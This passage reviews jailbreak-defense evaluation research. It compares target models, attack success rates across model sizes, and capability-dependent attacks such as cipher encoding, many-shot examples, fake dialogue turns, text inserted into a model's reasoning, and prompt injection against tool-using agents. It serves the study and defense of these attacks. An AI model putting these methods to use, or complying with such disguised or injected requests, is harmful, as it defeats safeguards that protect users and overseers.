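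The early Llama models can still be broken, since the attack that combines a template with random search usually succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat. A researcher who needs this model for comparison with old results should include such an attack. The exact version also matters, because Llama 3 8B is one of the four outliers and Llama 3.1 8B isn't.

### Published results and age

Early jailbreak papers relied heavily on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. This set was awkward because Vicuna was easy to jailbreak, while Llama 2 resisted most attacks written in ordinary prose. Niloy and Rahaman still used a Mistral 7B model in 2026.

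Jailbreak researchers still use old models. To cover the models in recent research, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Three of those seven are among Panfilov and colleagues' outliers.

Many recent papers have moved to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. These are the three main models in *TERM* and the three small ones in the SAGE and SelfDefend tests described earlier. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), which tests a way to make models comply by changing their activations, also uses them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chose the attack settings with the highest success rates on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its attacks are therefore partly tuned to those three models, and such attacks don't always work on others.

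Published results on the same model are useful mainly as a check. If the attack success rate on the undefended model is far from what others found with the same attack and settings, something in the setup is probably wrong. Without such results, nobody can easily tell whether the researcher ran the rival defenses properly.

But published numbers rarely replace a new run. The average attack success rate against undefended Llama 3.1 8B was 62% in *TERM* and 18% in one of Niloy and Rahaman's tests, because the attacks and judges differed. Niloy and Rahaman's results also can't be repeated exactly, because they set no random seed and didn't record which version of Ollama generated the answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that some attacks didn't reach their published success rates when the benchmark's developers tried them.

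By late 2026, the three standard models are about two years old. A model is probably too old if its developer has replaced it several times and the safety training has changed since. A few papers have started to use newer models. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* tests Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, and *TERM* adds Qwen3.5 9B and several Qwen3 models to its main three.

Newer models may leave less room for a defense to lower ASR. In *TERM*, the average undefended ASR was 33% on Qwen3 8B but only 5% on Qwen3.5 9B, where the defense lowered it by only one percentage point. The low starting ASR explains only part of this small effect, because ReNeLLM still succeeded on Qwen3.5 9B 31% of the time, and the defense reduced that only to 28%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defense reduced the same attack's ASR from 63% to 3%. Tests on Qwen3.5 9B should use attacks that still work on it, since an average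 over mostly failed attacks is a poor measure of the defense.

### License, size and four candidates

The license matters most for defenses that retrain the model. If the license doesn't let researchers share the retrained weights, others will have to repeat the training to check the result. Terms differ between developers and can change between versions, so it is worth reading them before starting.

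A larger model mainly makes white-box attacks and retraining harder to run. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tested Qwen2.5 only up to 14 billion parameters for lack of compute, although the family goes up to 72 billion. A single A100 has plenty of memory to run GCG on a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model is too large if the researcher has to drop the strongest attack or run it for fewer steps to finish on time.

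The table below compares the three standard models with Qwen3 8B. The ASRs and over-refusal rates come from *TERM*'s undefended runs. The ASRs leave out one of the seven attacks, which hides requests in a cipher. That attack always succeeded on the three standard models but never more than 9% of the time on the models added later, so the setup may have changed. The comparison with Qwen3 8B is therefore rough. The last column counts the defenses that *TERM* and *SoK* tested on each model.

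| Model | Released | Average undefended ASR | Lowest and highest ASR by attack | Over-refusal | Defenses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 56% | 39% to 78% | 5.6% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 52% | 8% to 97% | 5.0% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 65% | 10% to 99% | 13.7% | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 38% | 2% to 90% | 4.7% | 1 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest default because it has the most published results and all six attacks leave room to measure a change. Its main weakness is its age. Qwen3 8B is a reasonable choice for someone who prefers a more recent model and is willing to rerun the rival defenses. However, GCG succeeded on it only 2% of the time, so testing a defense on it would require other attacks.

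## Whether larger models resist jailbreaks better

A researcher who tests a defense on Llama 3.1 8B usually wants to draw conclusions about much larger models. It would help to know whether larger models are harder to jailbreak even without an added defense. Researchers have studied this since 2022 but disagree. As models grew, the attack success rate (ASR) fell in some tests, rose in a few and barely moved in many.

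### Early studies, 2022 to 2024

The oldest of these studies relied on human attackers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to chat with an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts. Each worker talked to randomly assigned models without knowing which ones they were. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four kinds:

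- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it behave like an assistant;
- the same model with 14 example conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- rejection sampling, in which the model with 14 examples wrote 16 answers and a second model, called a preference model, picked the two least harmful;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained the model to write answers that the preference model would score highly.

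The researchers also used a preference model to score the finished conversations and recorded the lowest score in each. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling gave the most protection and seemed to work partly by making the answers evasive, although RLHF caught up with it at 52 billion parameters.

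The RLHF result is weaker than it looks. RLHF trains a model to get high scores from a preference model, so it isn't surprising that the trained models scored well with one. Each model also had a preference model of its own size, so the 52-billion-parameter model had a larger preference model as well as more parameters of its own. The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size, but they are noisy. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with each other and with the original workers was fairly low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

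The crowdworkers also missed some attacks. For example, the researchers found informally that the RLHF model would produce harmful text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. A trend with model size in the crowdworkers' data might not hold for this attack.

Taken at face value, the preference scores are more informative about defenses than about model size. RLHF started from the model with 14 example conversations, which did not become more robust as it grew. The gap between the two widened with size, so RLHF had a larger effect on larger models. Testing RLHF only at 2.7 billion parameters would have underestimated its effect, even though the models without it were about equally easy to attack at every size.

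Mazeika and colleagues later cited this study as evidence that larger models are harder to attack, although it found this for only one of four kinds of model. Their own 2024 tests didn't support the idea, since attack success rates were stable across sizes within each model family. For example, GCG succeeded 31.8% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on the 13B version.

The table, taken from their full results, gives the ASR of GCG and PAIR over all text requests, in percent. The full results differ slightly from those two figures. A dash means there is no result.

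| Family | GCG, 7B | GCG, 13–14B | GCG, 70–72B | PAIR, 7B | PAIR, 13–14B | PAIR, 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| Vicuna | 65.5 | 67.0 | – | 53.5 | 47.5 | – |
| Baichuan 2 | 61.5 | 62.3 | – | 37.3 | 52.3 | – |
| Qwen | 59.2 | 62.9 | – | 50.2 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Koala | 60.5 | 61.8 | – | 49.0 | 52.8 | – |
| Orca 2 | 46.0 | 50.7 | – | 57.3 | 55.8 | – |

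Between the 7B model and the next size up, GCG's success rate changed by less than 5 points in every family, rising in five and falling in one. PAIR's success rate changed more, rising by 15 points on Baichuan 2 and falling by 6 on Vicuna. By comparison, success rates on Llama 2 and Vicuna differed by more than 30 points for both attacks.

However, four of the six families stop at 13 billion parameters, which is less than twice 7 billion. If every doubling in size lowered ASR by 2 points, going from 7B to 13B would lower it by just under 2 points, while chance alone can easily move the difference between two models by up to 7 points when each gets 400 requests. Going from 7B to 400B would lower ASR by about 12 points. The 7B and 13B pairs are therefore too close in size to reveal a gradual trend that might matter for much larger models.

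Llama 2 is more informative because its models go up to 70 billion parameters. GCG succeeded slightly more often on the largest model than on the smallest, with a 95% interval on the difference of about −2 to +12 percentage points. So a tenfold increase in size gave Llama 2 little or no protection against GCG.

Mazeika and colleagues' tables contain exceptions within particular model families, in addition to the one for copyrighted text. On requests that refer to an accompanying passage of text, PAIR's success rate rose with model size on Llama 2, from 19% to 21% to 36%, and fell on Qwen, from 80% to 71% to 56%. Each rate is based on 100 requests, and a table this large will contain a few striking patterns that are due to chance. Still, an average over both families would show little change, so a flat average doesn't prove that size has no effect in any family.

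Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EasyJailbreak*, ran 11 attacks on two of the same families. Average ASR rose slightly with model size, from 31% to 37% for Llama 2 and from 77% to 83% for Vicuna. Much of this rise comes from one attack that writes requests in cipher. Its success rate rose from 61% to 90% on Llama 2 and from 28% to 76% on Vicuna. Without it, the average rises by only 3 points on Llama 2 and 2 on Vicuna. GCG succeeded equally often at both sizes in each family. Zhou and colleagues noted that they had not yet tested larger models, such as Llama 2 70B.

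### Models without safety training

Chat models of different sizes may also differ in their training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (ICML 2025) avoids much of this problem by using Pythia, a series of models with the same training data and very similar designs. It tests Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

Pythia models have no refusal training to jailbreak, so the researchers turned them into classifiers. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels, and trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two AI conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the longer of two words.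 The researchers used only the first four tasks for Qwen2.5.

An attack adds a short string to the text to make the classifier change its answer, for example to let a spam email through. The study used three attacks:

- RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens (the word fragments that models read) until one works or the budget runs out.
- GCG also adds ten tokens, which it finds with the help of the model's gradients.
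- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. It doesn't need the model's gradients.

An attack counts as a success only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand. The smallest Pythia model got only about 59% of the harmlessness comparisons right, barely better than guessing. If every wrong answer counted as a successful attack, this model would have an attack success rate of 41% before anyone attacked it. The rule excludes these errors, but differences in ability may still affect the results, because a model that is almost guessing will get many answers right by luck or by a narrow margin, and such answers are probably easy to overturn.

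Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but this depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack success rate was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On word length, size made no apparent difference. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help with film reviews and harmlessness but not with spam, and the result for helpfulness was unclear. The other attacks gave similarly mixed results.

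Comparing Pythia models comes close to testing size alone, so these results are good evidence against a general rule that larger models are more robust. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because making a spam filter miss an email is quite different from persuading a chat model to help with a crime, and none of these classifiers had safety training that an attack could undo.

The result was much clearer in the study's only test on chat models, in which the researchers used GCG to attack Qwen2.5 with harmful questions from StrongREJECT. ASR fell steadily as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers believe safety training is the reason, partly because larger models in their other experiments needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

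Incomplete safety training is a more plausible explanation for the trend than a lack of ability, which would make the small models look more robust rather than less. The smallest model answered nearly half of the harmful questions without any attack, so it may have been close to answering many of the others. If so, the test may mostly have measured how well the safety training had worked at each size.

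It is also unclear what counts as attacking two models equally hard. The same number of GCG steps takes roughly 28 times as much computation on a model with 14 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. Larger Pythia classifiers took more steps to break, while Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number, but larger models in both families always took more computation. Larger Qwen2.5 models could therefore appear no more robust than smaller ones if every attack gets the same number of steps, but more robust if every attack gets the same amount of computation.

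Results from the Qwen2.5 chat models and Ganguli and colleagues' RLHF models suggest that larger models benefit more from safety training. Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation. Meta's training included several rounds of attacks by human testers, yet GCG broke the 70B version at least as often as the 7B one.

### What a correlation across seven models can show

Niloy and Rahaman sent the same 250 prompts to seven open models and compared each model's attack success rate (ASR) with its size. Their main measure counts answers that the judge rated as harmful or partly harmful. The last column counts only the fully harmful ones.

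| Model | Parameters (billions) | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7 | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 20.0% | 2.8% |

They report a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between model size and ASR, with a p-value of 0.12. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, so the negative value means that larger models tended to be more robust. The p-value means that if size and ASR were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up about 12% of the time. This is above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

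Niloy and Rahaman conclude that "model size does not predict adversarial robustness". This doesn't follow, because a result can fail to reach significance either when there is no relationship or when there is too little data to detect one. A standard approximation for the 95% interval on a correlation across seven models gives

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(-0.64)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{7-3}}\right)\approx -0.94\ \text{to}\ 0.22.$$

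The results are therefore compatible with a very strong tendency for larger models to be more robust, no tendency at all, or a slight tendency for them to be less robust.

With seven models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant. Even if the true correlation were −0.64, a study of this size would miss it about two times out of three. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 17 models, or about 85 if the true correlation were −0.3.

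The seven models are also a poor sample for studying the effect of size. Five have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and three are Llama models from Meta. Only Phi-4 has more than 9 billion, and it also served as the judge, so it graded its own answers. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did.

The correlation also depends on what counts as harmful. It changes from −0.64 to +0.32 if we count only the fully harmful answers, so we can't conclude much from it about size. The positive value isn't evidence that larger models are weaker, because some of the percentages are based on very few answers (three out of 250 for Llama 3.2).

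### Peaks at middle sizes

*JailBound* tested 46 models from 13 families and found that ASR did not steadily rise or fall with model size. It was highest at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B writes the initial attack prompts. For each open model, a search then adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside that model, using the model's own gradients, and converts the result back into text.

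*JailBound* proposes one hypothesis, that a model's capacity affects both how well it understands a complicated attack and how well it recognizes the malicious intent. If understanding came first as models grew, a mid-sized model could be the easiest to break, because a small model wouldn't understand the attack and a large one would recognize its intent. The paper doesn't test this, and it cautions against reading the peaks as evidence of a particular threshold.

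Chance could produce peaks like these. If a series has five sizes and ASR varies randomly between them, the highest value will fall on one of the three middle sizes 60% of the time. This would happen in three separate series about 22% of the time. The Qwen2.5 peak may also be related to the prompts, which come from a modified version of the most vulnerable model in that series. *JailBound* cites reports on both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so its Gemma curve may combine two generations.

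The Qwen2.5 result also conflicts with the StrongREJECT test, where the 14-billion-parameter chat model was the most robust, although it was the most vulnerable of its series in *JailBound*. In the StrongREJECT test, GCG added ten tokens to a plain harmful question, whereas *JailBound* starts from prompts that use tricks such as persuasion and deception. The scoring also differed, since the StrongREJECT test left out questions that the model had answered before the attack. Whether a larger Qwen2.5 model looks safer may therefore depend on the attack and the scoring.

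*JailBound*'s results for individual models also differ from those of other studies. Among the eleven models of 6 to 9 billion parameters it compared, Mistral 7B had the lowest ASR, at 50%, but in Niloy and Rahaman's tests it had the highest of seven models. Qwen3.5 9B had an ASR of 72% in *JailBound* but averaged only 5% in *TERM*. When results for the same model, or at least for models with nearly the same name, differ this much between studies, a modest trend with size in any one study is hard to trust.

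### What else changes with size

Even within a model family, a developer might do more safety training on its largest model, which would make size seem protective even if the extra parameters had no effect. Or it might do more of it on a small model that people can run without any filters, which could hide a real benefit of size.

Small models can also learn from large ones. Much of Qwen2.5's training data came from larger models, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* suggests this as one reason robustness differed less between sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. If so, small Qwen2.5 models get some of their robustness from larger ones, and comparing sizes within the family will underestimate how much size affects robustness in models trained independently.

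Comparing models built on the same base gives some idea of how much the later stages of training matter. Llama 2 Chat, Orca 2 and Vicuna 1.5 are all built on Llama 2, but different groups did the later training. In Mazeika and colleagues' results, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time against the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, 46.0% against Orca 2 and 65.5% against Vicuna. At 13B, the rates were 30.0%, 50.7% and 67.0%. The choice of later training changed the success rate by up to 37 points, while nearly doubling the size changed it by less than 5. This strongly supports the researchers' view that training matters more than size, at least between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

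Models that share a name may not be a family in this sense. Sarabamoun (2025, *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*) disguised ten harmful prompts with invisible characters, look-alike letters, scrambled words and encodings such as Base64. The study made more than 2,800 attempts on seven models. For the four named DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate was 78.0% at 7 billion parameters, 40.0% at 8 billion, 78.5% at 14 billion and 64.0% at 32 billion. Sarabamoun treats these four as one family and concludes that training probably matters more than size.

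Size alone is very unlikely to explain why ASR falls 38 points between the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models and rises again at 14 billion. More likely, the 8-billion-parameter model differs from the others in some other way. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training an existing small model on a larger model's answers. That existing model, or base, may come from another company, and a developer can use different bases for different sizes. If the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started from a different base than the other two, the comparison is between model families and tells us almost nothing about size. Anyone who wants to cite these numbers as evidence about size should first look up each model's base.

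Sarabamoun gives intervals of about 4 points on either side, but all the attempts are variations on the same ten prompts, so results for other harmful requests could differ by much more. Relying on so few prompts would probably affect all four models in similar ways, though, and is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A better comparison would take base models of several sizes with the same pretraining, give each the same safety training, and attack them all with several methods. Ganguli and colleagues came fairly close in 2022. They trained all three sizes themselves in the same way, except that they used a larger preference model for each larger model. It is also unclear what "the same safety training" should mean. If larger models learn more from each example, giving every size the same number of examples will leave the larger ones better trained, and people would disagree about whether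 that is a benefit of size or a confounder.

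## Attacks that work better on more capable models

Zhou and colleagues' cipher attack worked much better on models with 13 billion parameters than on models with 7 billion. One likely reason is that a model has to decode the request before it can carry it out. A model that can't decode the request therefore looks safe even though it hasn't refused.

Many other attacks need some skill from the target. They may hide the request in a long set of instructions, lead up to it over several turns of conversation, or show the model dozens of examples to copy. Larger models are usually better at following long instructions, keeping track of a conversation, and learning from examples. But they may also be better at noticing that a request is harmful, so greater capability could raise or lower the ASR.

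The idea that some attacks work better on more capable models goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work on models with safety training. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these goals in conflict. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. For example, a model may have learned to read Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. Both explanations suggest that new abilities can create new weaknesses, since a Base64 attack works only on a model that can read Base64.

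### Opposite trends behind a flat average

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* shows this pattern in 59 models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model received 70 harmful questions, both as plain requests and through 11 attacks. Size had almost no relation to the average ASR (Spearman correlation +0.11), but larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two of the attacks. The correlation was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which repeatedly mutates human-written jailbreak templates, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate template with a string found by search.

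Capability mattered even more than size. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were much less likely to answer plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71). But Crescendo, an attack that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually steers it toward the harmful request, was more likely to work on them (+0.54).

An average can hide such differences, as the results for Qwen3 show. The table gives the ASR in percent. PEZ is an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string to add to the request. The 14-billion-parameter model is one of two larger models the study included for comparison.

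| Attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 35.7 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| PEZ | 43.4 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
| AutoDAN | 48.6 | 70.0 | 48.6 | 10.0 |
| SimpleAdaptive | 41.4 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 95.7 |
| Crescendo | 30.0 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Average, including seven other attacks | 45.2 | 50.4 | 40.5 | 40.6 |

The averages for the 4B and 14B models are almost identical, yet SimpleAdaptive's success rate rose by 26 points between them and AutoDAN's fell by 39. With 70 questions per model, chance can move a difference by about 16 points, so it could explain the rise for Crescendo but not these two changes. A researcher who used only one of these two attacks would conclude that the 14B model was either far safer (AutoDAN) or far less safe (SimpleAdaptive). The average also depends on the mix of attacks. Five of the 11 use the model's gradients to search for strings,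 and ASR might have risen with size if the benchmark had included more multi-turn attacks instead.

The smallest models often resisted complicated attacks but still answered plain harmful requests. SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters answered 47% of the plain requests, but AutoDAN never worked on it. AutoDAN's success rate rose to 34% on the 360-million version and 61% on the 1.7-billion version, while plain requests succeeded about as often on all three. MobiLlama 0.5B answered 53% of plain requests, but Crescendo succeeded against it only once in 70 tries.

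To find out why, the researchers had another model rate how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks gave the least relevant answers, and the relevance of their answers fell the most when an attack replaced the plain request. This supports the explanation that these models lost track of what the attacker wanted. The small models also resisted jailbreaks in languages with little training data, apparently because they understood those languages poorly.

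Capability can affect how well attacks work even when model size stays the same. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini comes in two versions, one that can process about 4,000 tokens at a time and one that can process 128,000. Three attacks with long prompts or conversations succeeded 23% of the time on average against the short-context version and 37% against the long-context version. The researchers suggest that the short-context version may cut off or fail to retain part of the attack. But many of these prompts probably fit into 4,000 tokens, so the difference may have more to do with how Microsoft trained the long-context version.

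The relevance ratings are more convincing evidence that weak models fail to follow attacks than the correlations are, because the 59 models also differ in their training.

### Smaller and larger models from the same family

Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, tested an attack that asks a harmless question and then asks for a contrasting answer. The model has to work out the harmful content itself, which takes some reasoning. They compared smaller and larger versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On three sets of 50 requests, the attack's average success rate was about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points higher on the larger models.

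Combining the three sets gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points around the average increase, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The OpenAI pair is a poor test of size because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes and the models belong to different generations. The other four pairs are better comparisons, although their training may also have differed.

The attack also shows why it isn't enough to check that a model refuses plain requests. Each of the five models in the main tests answered at most 4% of those, but contrastive questions succeeded 67% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 37% on Llama 2 7B. GCG, which doesn't need the target to reason, succeeded more often on Llama 2 (17%) than on Llama 3.1 (11%). Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the strong results on Llama 3.1 8B to its reasoning ability. That may be part of the reason, but Llama 2 is also unusually resistant to most attacks written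 in ordinary prose.

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks that insert invented earlier turns into a conversation, so that the model treats them as things it has already said. The first makes it seem that the model has begun to comply. The second gives it a word-substitution task, which disguises the request and delays the harmful answer. Larger models were more vulnerable in every family tested except Llama 3.

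The table shows their results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with each attack limited to one query per request. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, first for the smaller model and then for the larger one. PAIR and ReNeLLM are older attacks they ran for comparison.

| Models | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Dialogue injection, first version | Dialogue injection, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
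| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.6 → 11.7 | 25.6 → 19.0 | 57.1 → 1.0 | 60.2 → 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 1.1 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 21.7 | 0.0 → 21.7 | 65.4 → 73.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 14.2 → 20.8 | 48.7 → 47.3 | 90.6 → 87.7 | 28.7 → 39.4 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 9.2 → 13.3 | 51.2 → 47.8 | 4.4 → 13.3 | 27.9 → 52.8 |

PAIR did better on the larger model in all four pairs, and ReNeLLM did worse in all four. ReNeLLM also requires the target to follow a disguised task, so a demanding attack doesn't always work better on a larger model. Even the smaller models may have been capable enough to follow the disguised task. If so, better recognition of harm would matter more than better understanding of the task.

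Meng and colleagues think larger models are more vulnerable because black-box attacks exploit their greater usefulness. They suggest Llama 3 70B is an exception because its training data run to December 2023, nine months later than the 8B version's, so its safety data may also be newer. This is a guess, since the cutoff date is weak evidence of how Meta did the safety training. Llama 3 8B is one of the models that Panfilov and colleagues found unusually robust, yet both forms of dialogue injection succeeded on it more than half the time.

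### Learning from examples and continuing a thought

An attacker can also fill a prompt with hundreds of examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, then add a new request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that this tends to work better on larger models. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which generally improves with size.

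They found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law. Let *L* be the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, which is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. With *n* examples in the prompt,

$$L(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Here *C* is the value of *L* with one example, and α measures how quickly the model learns from additional examples. Suppose an attacker needs to reduce *L* to a tenth of *C*. This takes 100 examples if α = 0.5, but only about 22 if α = 0.75. (These values are invented.) If the larger model has the higher α, a test with 30 examples might break it but make the smaller one look safe, even though a longer prompt would break the smaller one too. Evaluators should therefore try several prompt lengths.

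Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of this research, reports that harmless tasks follow similar power laws. This suggests that the attack uses the same ability that lets a model learn a useful task from examples. The models tested, such as Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 70B, are old, so newer ones may respond differently.

Some models can even follow text in their own reasoning too closely. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless question to models that write out a chain of thought before answering, then inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak prompt into each model's thoughts. They used 200 harmful questions from HarmBench and ten jailbreak prompts on the R1-Distill, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep series of models.

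The smallest model in each series, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, was the most robust. It was also the most likely to ignore the inserted text and answer the user's original question. Larger models did worse, although the largest wasn't always the worst. When the researchers put almost the same attack in the user's message instead, larger R1-Distill models resisted it better than smaller ones.

An inability to understand the attack doesn't explain these failures well. In a separate test with harmless problems, larger R1-Distill models were better at recognizing irrelevant thoughts when asked about them directly. But when such a thought appeared in their own reasoning, they were more likely to continue with it. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model, and in 28 of them the model continued in the style of the inserted thought. Anyone running an open-weight model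 can insert text into its reasoning. With closed models, an attacker would probably need an indirect route, such as a web page that the model reads while thinking.

### Prompt injection

Capability also matters for prompt injection, a separate threat, because an AI agent that can't use its tools properly can't carry out an attacker's hidden instructions. Early benchmarks, including BIPIA (Yi, Xie et al., 2023) and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024), found that more capable models were easier to hijack.

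In newer results on AgentDojo, attack success does not rise steadily with model size. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, attacked agents built on Qwen models of different sizes. The attack success rate was 0.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 41.8% at 4 billion and 18.7% at 14 billion. When not under attack, the agents completed 10.2%, 30.8% and 27.7% of harmless tasks, respectively.

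The smallest agent was therefore mostly just bad at using tools. But poor tool use can't explain much of the fall in attack success between 4 and 14 billion parameters, because the success rate dropped by more than half while performance on harmless tasks barely changed. The 14-billion-parameter model may have resisted better, or the attacks may suit the 4-billion-parameter model best, since it was the default target and Zhu and Yang may have trained their attack generator only against it. The scores on harmless tasks are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 54.0% for what appears to be the same 4-billion-parameter agent.

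Zhu and Yang also measured how far each attack got through the attacker's intended steps. Attacks on Google's Gemma 3 12B succeeded only 29.3% of the time, but on average they got 45.2% of the way, almost as far as attacks on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (46.6%). Some attacks may have failed because Gemma made mistakes after it had started to follow the attacker. Recording partial progress helps evaluators distinguish such mistakes from resistance.

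### Checking whether the model can follow the attack

A small target can make a defense look better than it is. If *c* is the share of attack prompts that the model can follow, and *r* is the share of those with which it complies, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=c\times r.$$

A defense is supposed to lower *r* by making the model refuse. But a defense that rewrites, scrambles or lengthens the prompt can also lower *c*, which usually hurts a weak model more. In the invented example below, the defense doesn't make either model more likely to refuse.

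| Model | Prompts it can follow | Compliance when it follows | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no defense | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Small, with defense | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Large, no defense | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Large, with defense | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The defense effect is 32 points on the small model and 4 on the large one. A researcher who tested only the small model would think the defense had stopped most of the attacks.

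Retokenization, a defense that splits words into unusual pieces, may work partly by making requests harder for the model to understand. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, it reduced the average ASR to nearly 20% for most attacks. But the researchers read the answers and found that it had also damaged the models' understanding. MobiLlama 1B misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. A more capable model might well guess the original words, which would make the defense much less effective.

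Evaluators can check for this problem by giving the undefended model a harmless version of the task the attack depends on, keeping the disguise the same and changing only the request inside it.

| What the attack requires | A harmless version |
|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | A request for a bread recipe in the same cipher |
| Following layered instructions | The same structure with a request for a packing list |
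| Reasoning by contrast | A question about keeping bread fresh and, by contrast, making it go stale |
| Learning from many examples | The same number of examples of an invented labeling rule, followed by a new case |
| Keeping track of a long conversation | A harmless last question that makes sense only in light of the earlier turns |
| Using tools, for prompt injection | An open request from the user for a harmless task with similar tool calls |

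Evaluators should count refusals and misunderstandings separately, because a model that refuses everything in cipher may still read the cipher well. If the model misunderstands more than about half of the harmless versions, the evaluator should choose a more capable target or leave that attack out of the average. This cutoff is arbitrary, and with 50 prompts a result near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

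The same prompts are worth running again with the defense in place. If the model being tested misunderstands more of them, the defense probably works partly by making prompts harder to read, and that part of its effect may shrink on a larger model. If the model being tested refuses more of them, the defense is causing over-refusal.

If an attack succeeds less often than the plain request, as AutoDAN did on the smallest SmolLM2, the disguise may be confusing the model more than it helps the attacker. Checking for this takes no extra runs.

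A model could pass this check and still be too weak for the real task, because a bread recipe takes less knowledge than many harmful requests. The check also doesn't suit attacks like GCG, whose added strings contain no instructions for the model to follow. A pass shows only that the model can follow the attack, not that a larger model would respond to the defense in the same way.

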